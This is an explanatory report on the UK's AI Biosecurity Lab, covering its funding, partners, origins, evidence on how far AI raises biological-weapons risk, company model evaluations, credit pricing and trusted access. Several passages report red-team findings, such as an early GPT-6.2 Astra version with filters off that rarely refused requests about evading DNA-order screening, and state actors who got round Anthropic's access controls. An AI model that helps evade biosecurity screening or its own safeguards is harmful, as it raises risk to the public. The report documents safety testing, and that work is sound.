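# The UK AI Biosecurity Lab

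## What did the UK government announce on 24 October 2026?

On 24 October 2026 the UK government announced that it was setting up the AI Biosecurity Lab (AIBL), an independent non-profit organisation that will use artificial intelligence to defend against disease outbreaks and biological attacks. The government will contribute £100 million. The American AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million more in computing, use of their models and technical help, rather than cash. The lab will first work on finding biological threats earlier and speeding up the development of vaccines, treatments and other medical products against them.

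Two departments announced the lab, and their descriptions of it differed slightly. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), published at 00:01, covers only the lab. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published at 06:00, covers a much larger set of spending plans and mentions the lab in part of one bullet point.

Biosecurity is the protection of people, animals and plants against harmful biological agents. A biological threat can be a natural outbreak, an accidental release or a deliberate attack with an organism or a toxin. *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), the UK government's latest yearly report on carrying out its 2023 strategy, discussed all three. The natural outbreaks it listed included a cluster of hantavirus infections aboard a cruise ship in the South Atlantic and an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus disease, a form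 of Ebola, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. The World Health Organization declared the Ebola outbreak an international emergency in May 2026. The government expected the risk of accidents to rise as more laboratories handle dangerous pathogens. Its example of a deliberate threat was the toxin found in samples from the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny.

A medical countermeasure is a vaccine, treatment, diagnostic test or other medical product used against such a threat. Biosurveillance is the continuous collection and analysis of data to detect outbreaks and unusual organisms early. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which currently come from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These models can write software, summarise a legal contract or discuss a virus, unlike the specialised models that scientists train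 on biological data alone. The lab expects to use both kinds.

### The lab as the Cabinet Office described it

The Cabinet Office gave two reasons for the lab. AI can speed up research and help scientists discover countermeasures, but more capable systems also create new biological risks and "could lower barriers to harmful activity". The "AI" in the lab's name refers mainly to its use of AI as a research tool. The Cabinet Office wants the research to cover many kinds of biological risk, "including those enabled by advances in AI", so the lab's remit includes ordinary influenza outbreaks as well as weapons designed with a chatbot's help.

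The lab's mission is to strengthen biosecurity "by harnessing frontier AI", and to build practical capabilities that help the UK to understand, prevent, detect and respond to biological threats. Those four verbs are the headings of the 2023 strategy, and the UK government attaches a fairly definite meaning to each:

- Understanding means knowing which risks the country faces now and may face later, and getting the data to the people who need it.
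- Prevention means stopping risks from emerging or from reaching the UK, which includes keeping states and others from acquiring biological weapons.
- Detection means finding, characterising and reporting a threat as early and reliably as possible.
- Response means limiting the harm and getting back to normal.

The lab's first projects cover much less of this list than its mission does. Earlier warning belongs under detection. Vaccines and treatments belong under response, where the government already aimed to be able to scale up their discovery and development within 100 days. The Cabinet Office named no first project under prevention, which would include work such as making it harder to misuse AI models or obtain dangerous materials. The lab may take on such work later, since its mission clearly allows it.

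Under its two initial aims, the lab is to develop and deploy capabilities. This wording suggests that the government wants public bodies and companies to have working tools, not just published research.

The lab's named partners are companies and public bodies. OpenAI and Anthropic will supply trusted access, meaning that vetted users get models or permissions that the public does not. Google DeepMind will join research collaborations but commits only that it "will look to provide" similar access to its Gemini models. Basecamp Research, a London company that builds AI models of biology, will share its models and expertise. The public partners include the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA), which handles infectious disease and other threats to health; the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the research arm of the Ministry of Defence; and the Animal and Plant Health Agency (APHA),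 which deals with diseases and pests of livestock and crops. The UK government's *Network of National Biosecurity Centres* describes a formal network of state-owned facilities through which these three already collaborate. The medicines regulator, the MHRA, will work with the lab on preparing for health emergencies and regulating AI-designed medicines. The Cabinet Office also expects academic partners but named none.

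### The Treasury's narrower version

The Treasury announced £165 million for a National AI Biosecurity Initiative. The lab gets £100 million "to apply AI to the detection and surveillance of biological threats", which is its only task in the Treasury's release. The other £65 million is to strengthen biosurveillance and to develop medical countermeasures for "priority pathogens", the disease-causing organisms that the government worries about most. As described in the release, both parts of the funding cover surveillance, but the lab's part does not cover vaccines or treatments.

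The Treasury most likely mentioned only surveillance because it had to fit the lab into half a sentence. The Cabinet Office's much longer account is the better guide. It lists countermeasures as one of only two initial aims and describes joint work with the medicines regulator that would make little sense if the lab did only surveillance. Still, the Treasury's wording could reflect a real division of labour, in which most of the lab's public money goes on detection and other bodies lead on countermeasures with the £65 million. This remains possible because the Cabinet Office did not say how the lab will split its £100 million between the two tasks.

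Press coverage repeated the discrepancy. Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) followed the Treasury's account, in which £100 million goes to a laboratory that detects threats and £65 million goes to countermeasures. Stan's *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) used the Cabinet Office's text and said the lab would handle both threat detection and countermeasures.

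Reporters also differed on whether the lab exists yet. Moon (2026), in *The UK is investing $134 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab*, wrote that the UK "has established" it, and Tech.eu's headline was *UK government launches AI Biosecurity Lab to tackle emerging biological threats* (2026). The Cabinet Office mostly described the lab as still to come. It wrote that the government "is establishing" the lab, which "will be" the world's first of its kind (a claim that needs separate examination) and "will operate" as a non-profit. But it also wrote, in the same text, that the lab "is being launched" as part of the wider initiative. On 24 October the government promised money and stated the lab's purpose, but, as Stan pointed out that day, it did not announce a director, a site or a start date.

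### The package around the lab

The biosecurity initiative was the largest item in a package of about £600 million for AI, which Chancellor John Healey announced four days before the Budget of 28 October. The other security items were £120 million for the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks; £60 million for a National Cyber Shield, which will use AI agents to improve cyber defences; and £70 million for a National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre, which will look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

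The rest of the announcement covered industrial and economic policy. Reuters listed £60 million for a fund that invests in British AI companies, £60 million for AI research and procurement contracts, £30 million for regional mayors, £23 million for research on AI's economic effects, £18 million for a chip design academy and £15 million for a prize for AI solutions to public policy problems. The items with a stated value add up to £621 million. Security accounts for £415 million of that, or two-thirds, and the lab alone for about a sixth. For comparison, Reuters added that Anthropic had more than $12 billion in operating expenses the year before.

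Three ministers commented in the Treasury's release, but only one mentioned the lab. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, said it would be "a major new global institution" bringing together scientific expertise to protect people from emerging biological threats. He also said that Britain could not "afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas", which is a little awkward because the lab's two largest corporate backers are American. Healey spoke about jobs and growth, and promised "a distinctively British approach to AI" that would not leave workers behind. Dan Jarvis, the security minister, said the investment would help the UK use AI to strengthen national security and stay ahead of people who want to use it to do harm.

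Jarvis had been more specific about biology earlier in the year. Imperial College London's *Imperial launches Biosecurity Network of Excellence* describes a conference where he warned in a video message that biological threats were becoming "more complex, more frequent and more interconnected" and called for government, industry and universities to prepare together.

### How the plan came about

The policy behind the lab dates from 2023, when Rishi Sunak's government published its Biological Security Strategy, which aimed to make the country resilient to a spectrum of biological threats by 2030. Its commitments included a Biothreats Radar to monitor threats in real time and a minister responsible for the strategy. Keir Starmer's government continued the strategy. In the foreword to the UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy Implementation Report June 2023* (2025), a minister warned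 that the advances in engineering biology that were producing better treatments also offered opportunities to hostile states and groups.

The lab's closest forerunner was a small competition in spring 2026 called Biosecurity Frontiers. UK Defence Innovation, which finds and funds new technology for defence and security, ran it for the Cabinet Office and cited rapid advances in AI as a source of both opportunity and misuse. According to Digital Watch's *UK Defence Innovation opens Biosecurity Frontiers competition with up to £2 million*, it invited proposals in three areas: detection and biosurveillance; AI with diagnostics, treatments and vaccines; and protective systems that do not involve drugs. The first two closely match the lab's two initial tasks. The government expected to fund five to seven projects, starting in September 2026 and lasting up to a year, from a budget one-fiftieth the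 size of the lab's. So the Cabinet Office had settled on these two problems months before October, and the lab added greater scale and a dedicated organisation.

In July 2026 the UK government made faster development of "defences against AI-assisted biological threats" one of the priorities of its new approach to biosurveillance. By September Andy Burnham had replaced Starmer as prime minister, and AI risk had become front-page news after Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee, warned that the technology could cause human extinction. Ahmed (2026), in *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’*, asked Narayan about the warning at the Labour Party's conference. Narayan took it seriously, though he thought the steps from present dangers to extinction "quite significant and severe". He was most concerned about cyber attacks, and then about the spread of AI tools "in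 a way that drives up biochemical risk". He said that testing models was good "but clearly insufficient", and that countries had to build defences as well. The case for the lab is that AISI can find out what a model can do, but some dangerous capabilities will spread regardless and some outbreaks will have nothing to do with AI, so someone has to work on the defences themselves.

Narayan made a longer argument on 12 October in a speech at Imperial College London, published as *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026). He began with the factory laws of the Industrial Revolution. Parliament had passed laws to protect children in the mills, but they achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 Parliament created an inspectorate, at first with four inspectors for thousands of mills. He concluded that protecting people from a new technology requires "creating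 the institutions with deep expertise to act" as well as passing laws.

The comparison fits the lab only in part, because factory inspectors enforced the law, whereas the Cabinet Office has described no power for the lab to inspect companies or compel them to do anything. The claim about expertise still applies, that a government without its own specialists can do little about a fast-moving technology, whatever powers it has on paper. *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* (Woollacott, 2026) and *Minister sets out AI defence plans at Imperial event* (Carrillo, 2026) both led on cyber defence and Narayan's warning that a serious breach was "likely, if not inevitable", rather than treating the speech as a preview of a biosecurity lab.

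In his annual threat update on 13 October, Ken McCallum, the head of the domestic security service MI5, warned that AI could change the threat from biological weapons, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks*. Security incidents during tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had also added to the pressure on governments to act, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. McCallum's speech can hardly have prompted the lab, because eleven days is too short a time to design and fund an organisation of this size, but it may have helped ministers to present it.

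It is unclear who first proposed the lab, and the Cabinet Office credited nobody with the idea. In *A New National Purpose*, the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank close to Labour, had pressed ministers to spend faster on biosecurity. Its requests included wastewater surveillance at airports, safeguards around DNA synthesis and secure laboratory infrastructure. These overlap with the lab's interest in early detection, but they are very different from a non-profit that runs on frontier models.

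## How does AI change the risk from biological threats?

The government gives two reasons for the lab, that AI could lower barriers to harm and that it can speed up useful research, and both depend on the same abilities. A model that can work out why a vaccine researcher's experiment failed could do the same for someone trying to start an outbreak, unless a safeguard stops it. It is less clear how much difference this makes in practice. The best models now score far above specialist virologists on written tests, but in a large trial in the summer of 2025, access to AI made no statistically significant difference to how many beginners succeeded at real laboratory work.

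Researchers disagree about how much "uplift" AI models provide, meaning how much more a person can achieve with a model than with ordinary tools such as web search. The comparison matters because much worrying information is already in textbooks and journals, and a model that only repeats it adds little.

### Advisers and designers

Two kinds of AI system could change the risk in different ways. The first is general-purpose language models such as ChatGPT and Claude, which can explain, plan and troubleshoot. Much of laboratory biology depends on tacit knowledge, the practical details that people learn from a supervisor and seldom write down. A model that can supply some of this knowledge could enable more people to attempt something dangerous.

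Specialised biological models learn from data such as genetic sequences and protein structures to predict how molecules will behave or propose new ones. They are of little use to beginners but could extend what skilled users are able to make. Bettelheim and Owens (2026) reported in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* that researchers at Johns Hopkins, Oxford, Stanford and other universities had warned that AI models can forecast how pathogens evolve and help design parts of viruses. The researchers added that developers often release new biological models without basic safety assessments. In August 2026 a Stanford team reported that it had used generative AI to design a synthetic virus.

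Experts disagree about which kind of AI system deserves more worry. Some experts whom Bettelheim and Owens cited would prefer a future of purpose-built systems like Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, because such systems do not plan and act on their own. But once a developer lets anyone download a specialised model, no company can monitor how people use it.

The distinction between general-purpose and specialised biological models is also weakening. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published on 24 November 2026, described general-purpose models designing proteins through reasoning and code. In five cases, laboratory evidence showed that the designs bound to their targets. General models can also rebuild specialised ones. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested whether OpenAI's newest flagship model could reproduce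 published biological AI tools from the scientific papers alone. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), a version without safeguards scored between 78% and 107% across the tasks, in some cases beating the published tool. If this result holds more widely, withholding a specialised model will offer less protection than it used to when its makers have published how it works.

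### What the question sets measure

The cheapest way to look for uplift is to give a model hard questions and compare its answers with those of experts. The best-known set is the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical problems in virology laboratories, often with an image attached. Expert virologists scored 21.6% on questions in their own specialities, with web search allowed. OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44% in spring 2025, and SecureBio found that GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November 2026, scored about 61%. Astra did equally well on a newer version of the test that is harder to pass by shortcuts.

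Progress has been uneven lately. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that this earlier flagship, which OpenAI released to a limited group in June 2026, beat every previously tested model on three measures. GPT-6.2 Astra scored only about three percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the virology test, and it did worse on tests of molecular biology and highly specialised knowledge. SecureBio saw no "distinct step change" in biological ability. It also excluded refused questions from the scores, so they measure the model's knowledge rather than what an ordinary user could get from it.

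OpenAI runs its own risk evaluations, and those for its GPT-Rosalind models matter most here because the company is offering this life-sciences line to the lab. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (June 2026) described six biological and chemical tests, four of them on laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. One of these four had 108 questions about errors in well-known published procedures. Another had three questions on each of 52 procedures that scientists with PhDs had personally carried out, altered where necessary so that no copy existed online.

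The other two tests were about design. In one, existing software had rated five similar proteins as likely to bind to a target, and the model had to identify the only one that did. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time, and OpenAI set its threshold for concern at 50%. In the other, the model had to design better DNA sequences than a free, fairly simple program. OpenAI's threshold was winning 80% of the comparisons, and GPT-Rosalind-5.5 did much worse than the program. The model matched or beat the general-purpose GPT-5.5 on every test except one on virology, which OpenAI had not specially trained it in.

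OpenAI published its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) on 30 October, six days after the government announced the lab. Its risk evaluations keep the four tests of knowledge and troubleshooting but replace the two design tests with four on the function of protein variants, the packaging of a viral shell, the entry of viruses into cells, and the way bacterial viruses evolve alongside other genetic material. Half the biological tests now concern how molecules and viruses behave, up from a third. OpenAI evidently regards ability in these areas as a risk to track in a language model as well as in the specialised systems.

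Evaluators are also trying to make their tests more like real research. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, described three newer exercises: predicting whether experiments will support a hypothesis, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics; inventing new computational methods; and carrying out simulated laboratory work on harmless organisms. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* gave one reason for more realistic tests. Benchmarks built from the images that scientists select for their papers may miss the failed experiments and ambiguous images common in everyday lab work. A high score on such a benchmark may therefore reveal little about how well a model handles that work.

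### Trials with people

Uplift is the difference in performance between people with a model and people without one, so the most direct evidence comes from trials that compare the two groups. Most of these trials have tested only written or on-screen tasks.

AISI, the government's testing body, reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that people without specialist training were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for a difficult virology task with an AI model as with the internet alone. It also found that models outperformed PhD-level researchers on laboratory troubleshooting questions. In early 2026, Scale AI, an AI data company, and SecureBio reported that novices with language models were about four times as accurate on biology tasks as novices without them, and beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline. In a much smaller trial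 of Claude Opus 4 in spring 2025, Anthropic asked participants to plan, on paper, how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with the model scored 63% on average, against 25% for those with only the internet.

In a laboratory trial between June and August 2025, the research organisation Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to work with the internet alone or with the internet and language models. The novices attempted five practical tasks that together resembled part of a virology workflow. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did somewhat better in four of the five tasks. Its largest lead was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of the group without AI, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

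So few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate, and its result therefore doesn't prove that AI gives beginners no help. When the researchers pooled the tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a modest hindrance) to 2.6 (a substantial benefit). The trial does make it hard to believe that the models of mid-2025 multiplied beginners' practical success by four or five, as they had on paper.

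The models have improved considerably since then. Because a trial takes months to run and analyse, companies will always have replaced the models it tested by the time the results are ready. Nobody can tell from the present evidence whether the laboratory result would be the same with a model from late 2026.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic classify their models

The companies have acted before the trials have given a clear answer. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a set of internal rules, defines two levels of concern. A model reaches High capability in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. It reaches Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could do all the engineering work without people.

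ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, was the first model the company treated as High in biology, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*. OpenAI now routinely gives models this classification, including GPT-Rosalind-5.5, which was below Critical, and the updated GPT-5.6 models in August 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) has separate groups of evaluations for High and Critical. Attention has thus moved to the Critical threshold, which concerns experts and new threats, but most published trials still test beginners.

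Anthropic took a comparable step in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections called AI Safety Level 3. It did so as a precaution, saying it could no longer rule out that the model gave significant help to people with basic technical training. Bettelheim and Owens reported in September 2026 that Anthropic's most recent models still restrict biological research questions that people could misuse.

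These classifications are decisions about safeguards made under uncertainty, not measurements of uplift. The safeguards themselves are imperfect. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that AISI had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested. SecureBio found an example in October. OpenAI trains its models to refuse dangerous requests and runs separate filters that block dangerous exchanges. With the filters off, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2% of requests in a test about evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused all of them. Every version with the full safeguards had refused every request.

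### How large is the risk?

Sceptics point to the difficulty of laboratory work. Biological work goes wrong for reasons that are hard to put into words, and a beginner may not notice which detail to ask about. The Active Site result is what one would expect if the main obstacle were practical skill rather than information. The work also has many steps. If a project had ten steps and each succeeded half the time, with no second attempts, the whole project would succeed about once in a thousand tries. OpenAI makes a version of this argument, that a real change in risk is most likely once the success rate at each step passes a fairly high threshold.

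A ten-step project with a 50% chance of success at each step would succeed about one time in a thousand. If the chance per step rose to 90%, the project would succeed about a third of the time. Neither figure is a forecast, because real projects allow retries and their steps are not independent, but the comparison shows how a long period of little visible change could end quite quickly. Better advice would raise the success rate at some steps, and laboratory automation might perform others for a beginner.

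Materials are another obstacle. Even a person with a perfect plan needs equipment, supplies and somewhere to work, and companies that make DNA to order can screen requests for dangerous sequences. This is a good reason to think advice alone is not enough. But it is less reassuring than it was, because GPT-6.2 Astra with all its safeguards removed scored 70% on SecureBio's test of evading commercial screening software, slightly below GPT-6 Astra's 73%. The public has access to neither version, and a high score on this test does not show that someone could complete an order. Still, the results suggest that suppliers cannot assume today's screening will remain effective.

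The evidence that is hardest for the sceptics to explain concerns people who are not beginners. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases, found between December and August, in which people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. Kaelber (2026), in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, noted that the users had hidden which countries they were in. Two of the cases involved research that makes dangerous viruses more dangerous, which scientists also do for legitimate reasons. Anthropic did not think the cases showed that an attack made possible by Claude was close, but it did think they showed significant research linked to "state actors of concern who routinely evade our access controls" (quoted in Bettelheim and Owens).

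People like these already have training, equipment and colleagues, so the usual objections apply much less to them. No published trial of comparable size has measured what a model adds to a skilled team's laboratory work, and the larger uplift may be there. Intent is also hard to judge from a conversation, as Anthropic conceded, because people developing vaccines ask the same questions.

In a survey of more than 100 security specialists by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, 70% thought that AI meaningfully increased the risk of someone developing a biological weapon or would do so within two to three years. Their main worry was that AI would make this easier for less skilled groups and states. The respondents were well informed, but they had much the same incomplete evidence as everyone else, and the laboratory trial supports their main worry less well than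 the written tests do.

The government's claim that AI *could* lower barriers fits the evidence fairly well, mostly because it is cautious. AI's help with planning, troubleshooting on paper and computational design is large and well documented, but nobody has yet shown that it lowers barriers by much for a complete beginner working at a bench.

### What this implies for a lab that builds defences

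The lab's two initial tasks are defences, which limit the harm from an outbreak whether or not a person caused it. Their value therefore depends less on who is right about uplift, because the country would get earlier warning of influenza even if the sceptics are right. The tasks will not reduce the number of people who try to misuse a model. That is the role of the companies' safeguards, regulators and DNA suppliers, and some experts want much more of this work. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, told Bettelheim and Owens that the public needed to know that someone was reviewing the most powerful American models for high-end security risks.

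AI may also help defenders more than beginners with bad intentions. If people need hands-on skill and materials to make use of good advice, the advice is most useful to those who already have both, such as public health laboratories and vaccine developers. OpenAI argues that frontier AI should "meaningfully advantage those defenders", and has given access to GPT-Rosalind to the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccines against epidemic diseases. The argument is weaker for state weapons programmes, which also have skilled staff and equipment. Test scores are also limited evidence of real-world benefits, as they are of dangers. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored 63% on OpenAI's test of practical laboratory assistance, compared with 56% for GPT-5.5, but this doesn't show that it speeds up vaccine development.

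The dispute affects what the lab should build. Help for novices would mostly lead to more attempts with known organisms, for which health agencies may already have tests and sometimes treatments. Help for experts, and better design tools, would make unfamiliar organisms more likely. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security says the harms governments address should include, at a minimum, altered pathogens and entirely new biological constructs that could cause pandemics in people, animals or plants. A detection system that looks only for known threats could miss these, and stockpiled vaccines might not work against them. The lab would need ways to detect unfamiliar threats and to develop countermeasures after a threat appears.

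The lab could also add to the risk it exists to reduce if its own security fails. Its scientists will need models that answer questions the public versions refuse, and SecureBio pointed out that a company may switch off its filters for trusted users. A dishonest employee or someone with a stolen account could then use capabilities that the companies withhold from everyone else.

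## What do the lab's funding and access to AI models consist of?

The Cabinet Office put the lab's backing at "up to £300mn", of which only £100 million is public money. The lab can presumably spend that money on whatever it needs, but it cannot use the in-kind help from OpenAI and Anthropic to pay salaries or buy sequencing machines.

### What each company promised

The funding total is given as "up to" because Anthropic's contribution isn't fixed. The Cabinet Office put OpenAI's contribution at £100 million and Anthropic's at up to £100 million, so the companies' total could be anywhere between £100 million and £200 million. If Anthropic gave less than its maximum, the government's share of the total would rise, reaching half if Anthropic gave nothing.

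The two offers also differ in content. OpenAI's consists of compute (processing time on its computers) and model credits (an allowance to use its models up to a stated value), with trusted access alongside them. Anthropic's maximum of £100 million seems to cover credits, trusted access and "dedicated technical support" together. Trusted access is a permission with no obvious price, and a company can value its engineers' time in many ways, so it is hard to know how much model use the £100 million includes. HM Treasury simplified both offers to "up to £200 million in AI model credits". *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) repeated that description on the day of the Budget.

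The £300 million does not include contributions from Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, and the Cabinet Office put no value on them. DeepMind firmly promised only research collaborations with its scientists and biosecurity experts. It tentatively offered access to Gemini and specialised science models. Basecamp's promise is firmer, since the company "will provide" models and expertise for priority biosecurity problems. Basecamp trains its models on genetic sequences collected from organisms in the wild, and uses them to design molecules such as enzymes and possible medicines. Such a model might propose candidate treatments, which a general-purpose model could then help scientists compare and test.

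The government also wants philanthropic money so that the lab can do more over time, but the Cabinet Office did not name a donor or a fundraising target. The state's £100 million is the only money announced so far.

### What model credits are worth

A pound of credit is worth a full pound to the lab only if the lab would otherwise have spent that pound on the same company's models. If it had planned to spend £5 million a year on OpenAI's models for five years, the credits would save it £25 million, which it could spend on scientists instead. The other £75 million in credits would cover extra use that the lab had not thought worth paying for. That use is probably worth less to the lab than its list price, though it could be worth a lot if it lets the lab try analyses that nobody would have risked money on.

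OpenAI's cost is also likely to be well below £100 million. The list price of a model has to help cover research, training and staff as well as the electricity and chips used to answer questions, and only the cost of electricity and chips rises when the lab asks another question. In October 2026 OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*, gave a main price of $10 per million tokens of input for GPT-6 Astra, and prices from $5 to $60 for other grades of service for the same model. A token is a fragment of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. Unless OpenAI is selling the $5 service at a loss, it probably spends less than half the main price on running the model. Its cost would be higher if it were short of computing power and had to turn away paying customers to serve the lab.

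OpenAI may also benefit. Its *Rosalind Biodefense Program*, which explains how to apply for the scheme that the lab will use, says OpenAI is particularly interested in projects that also reveal new ways for AI systems to support life-science research. A national laboratory that works on hard biological problems would be a good source of that information.

Some of this help was already available. On 11 September, OpenAI opened GPT-Rosalind, its life-sciences model, to organisations worldwide that pass its checks, according to OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind*. It was also already giving approved biodefence projects free use of the model. The lab could therefore have applied for both without a government announcement. The October deal seems to add scale, a stated sum that the lab can plan around, and general computing as well as model use.

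The lab can't spend the £200 million of credits as cash, so the credits and the £100 million of cash together are not equivalent to £300 million of cash. The credits can still be a good gift. If they cost the companies little and help the lab a great deal, both sides benefit.

### How much use £100 million buys

The charge for a job depends on how much the model reads and writes. OpenAI gives the formula in its rates for business customers. With tokens counted in millions, it is:

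charge = (new input × input price) + (cached input × cached price) + (output × output price)

Cached input is text that the model has recently processed and that OpenAI keeps ready for reuse. It is billed at a tenth of the normal input price, which lowers the cost of running AI agents because they reread much of the same material at each of a task's many steps.

GPT-Rosalind's first published prices took effect on 5 October. The 6 November edition of OpenAI's *Flagship models* listed a newer model, GPT-6 Rosalind, at three times the price of the older ones, which were still listed. By 23 November, OpenAI listed only the newer model. The table below applies both sets of prices to two invented jobs. In the reading job, the model takes in 100,000 tokens, about as much text as a short book, and writes 10,000. In the agent job, it takes in 1 million new tokens and 20 million cached ones, and writes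 500,000. The table uses the exchange rate from Moon, which converted £100 million to $134 million.

| | Prices from 5 October | GPT-6 Rosalind, November |
|---|---|---|
| New input, per million tokens | $5 | $15 |
| Cached input, per million tokens | $0.50 | $1.50 |
| Output, per million tokens | $25 | $75 |
| Cost of one reading job | $0.75 | $2.25 |
| Reading jobs for £100 million | 179 million | 60 million |
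| Cost of one agent job | $27.50 | $82.50 |
| Agent jobs for £100 million | 4.9 million | 1.6 million |

Even at the higher price, if 100 scientists shared OpenAI's credits over five years, each could start about nine of the agent jobs every day, including weekends. Anthropic's credits would add to that. The lab will probably run short of scientists' time and laboratory capacity long before it uses up its credits, unless it runs large numbers of agents around the clock, which it might.

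The example leaves out the November list's separate rates for storing text in the cache, which are $18.75 per million tokens for 30 minutes and $37.50 for 12 hours. OpenAI also charges 10% more for processing data in a particular region, where it offers that service, and a lab that handles British health data may well want it. However, much routine work would not need a specialised model. GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest of OpenAI's main models, costs 1/150 as much per token as GPT-6 Rosalind, so the lab could use Luna to sort through papers and keep Rosalind for harder questions.

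The price of the specialised model may also change again. OpenAI describes the rate for GPT-6 Rosalind Research in its business version of ChatGPT as promotional, and guarantees it only until the end of 2026. The Cabinet Office did not say whether the lab's credits will follow list prices, come with a discount or expire. These terms matter because a fixed sum in pounds bought a third as much of OpenAI's best biology model in November as it had in early October. The newer model may be good enough to justify the difference, but the lab would have to pay it if OpenAI stopped selling the old one.

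### How long the money has to last

As Stan noted on the day of the launch, neither department said what period the £100 million covers. The lab's annual budget depends heavily on that period.

| Period | Government money per year | Company support per year, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | £33.3 million | £66.7 million |
| 5 years | £20 million | £40 million |
| 10 years | £10 million | £20 million |

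If each scientist or engineer cost £150,000 a year, including overheads, the three-year budget would pay for about 220 people and the ten-year budget for fewer than 70, with nothing left for equipment or experiments. Staff may cost more than that, because the lab hopes to hire from the AI industry, where pay is high.

The AI Security Institute's budget is a useful comparison, since the Cabinet Office wants the lab to attract the same sort of staff. The UK government gave the institute £240 million from its research budget for 2026–27 to 2029–30, an average of £60 million a year, before adding £120 million in October. The lab's public money would average a little more than half of the original £60 million a year if spread over three years, and a sixth of it if spread over ten.

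Existing budgets make a short funding period more likely than a long one. In the 2025 Spending Review, HM Treasury (2025) set departments' day-to-day budgets up to 2028–29 and their capital budgets up to 2029–30. Most organisations count salaries and model use as day-to-day spending, and buildings and large equipment as capital. If the lab began work in 2027 and had to stay within those budgets, its money for staff would be certain for about 15 to 27 months, depending on the month it started. HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) described all its policies as fully funded over its forecast, which runs to 2031–32. This suggests that the money exists, but the lab could still receive it quickly or slowly.

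It was also unclear at launch which department would pay. The Cabinet Office is an obvious candidate because it announced the lab. But the AI Security Institute's £240 million came from the research budget of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), and the lab's work would fit there too. If DSIT paid, the lab would be a small project in a large research budget, competing with the Met Office and the national academies when savings were needed, and a new organisation without results is easy to cut.

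### How trusted access works

Credits pay for model use, but the lab also needs permission to ask questions that the public versions refuse to answer. OpenAI has a trusted-access tier that lets vetted organisations use its ordinary models for biology. It directs those that need its most capable biological models to GPT-Rosalind. The Cabinet Office promised the lab access to OpenAI's "most capable relevant models" through Rosalind Biodefense.

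OpenAI set up Rosalind Biodefense to help trusted developers build defensive tools with GPT-Rosalind. It pays for their access and helps them launch. At the same time, it opened the model to selected US government bodies and allied partners that work on public health or biodefence. The lab could fit either group, as a non-profit developer or an allied government's partner. One early user, Fourth Eon Biosecurity, screens orders for synthetic DNA and planned to test whether the model could help analyse suspicious sequences. Another, the US government's Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, is examining how AI could help its scientists choose better candidates for countermeasures and connect computer simulations with experiments.

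Applicants first submit a written proposal explaining who will do the work, what they will do, where and when, and why it matters. They also describe how they will share their results and what they could achieve with different levels of funding. The form has separate sections on responsible use, security and the team's readiness. OpenAI reviews proposals as they come in and gives no detailed feedback on those it rejects, though applicants may revise and resubmit them.

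OpenAI then vets the organisation as well as the idea. *Request access*, the form OpenAI used during GPT-Rosalind's research preview, sets out the requirements. The organisation must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit. It needs a process for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by its own staff, a named person responsible for safety, and protection against intruders accessing its accounts. The person who submits the form must prove their identity with a government document. OpenAI kept the same broad criteria of public benefit, governance and security when the preview ended.

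OpenAI expects an approved organisation to let only people with a defined and approved need use the model, and to give each of them no more access than their work requires. The Biodefense programme covers work such as modelling epidemics, detecting outbreaks early, screening, and developing countermeasures. The October price list restricted GPT-Rosalind's research model to "approved internal research".

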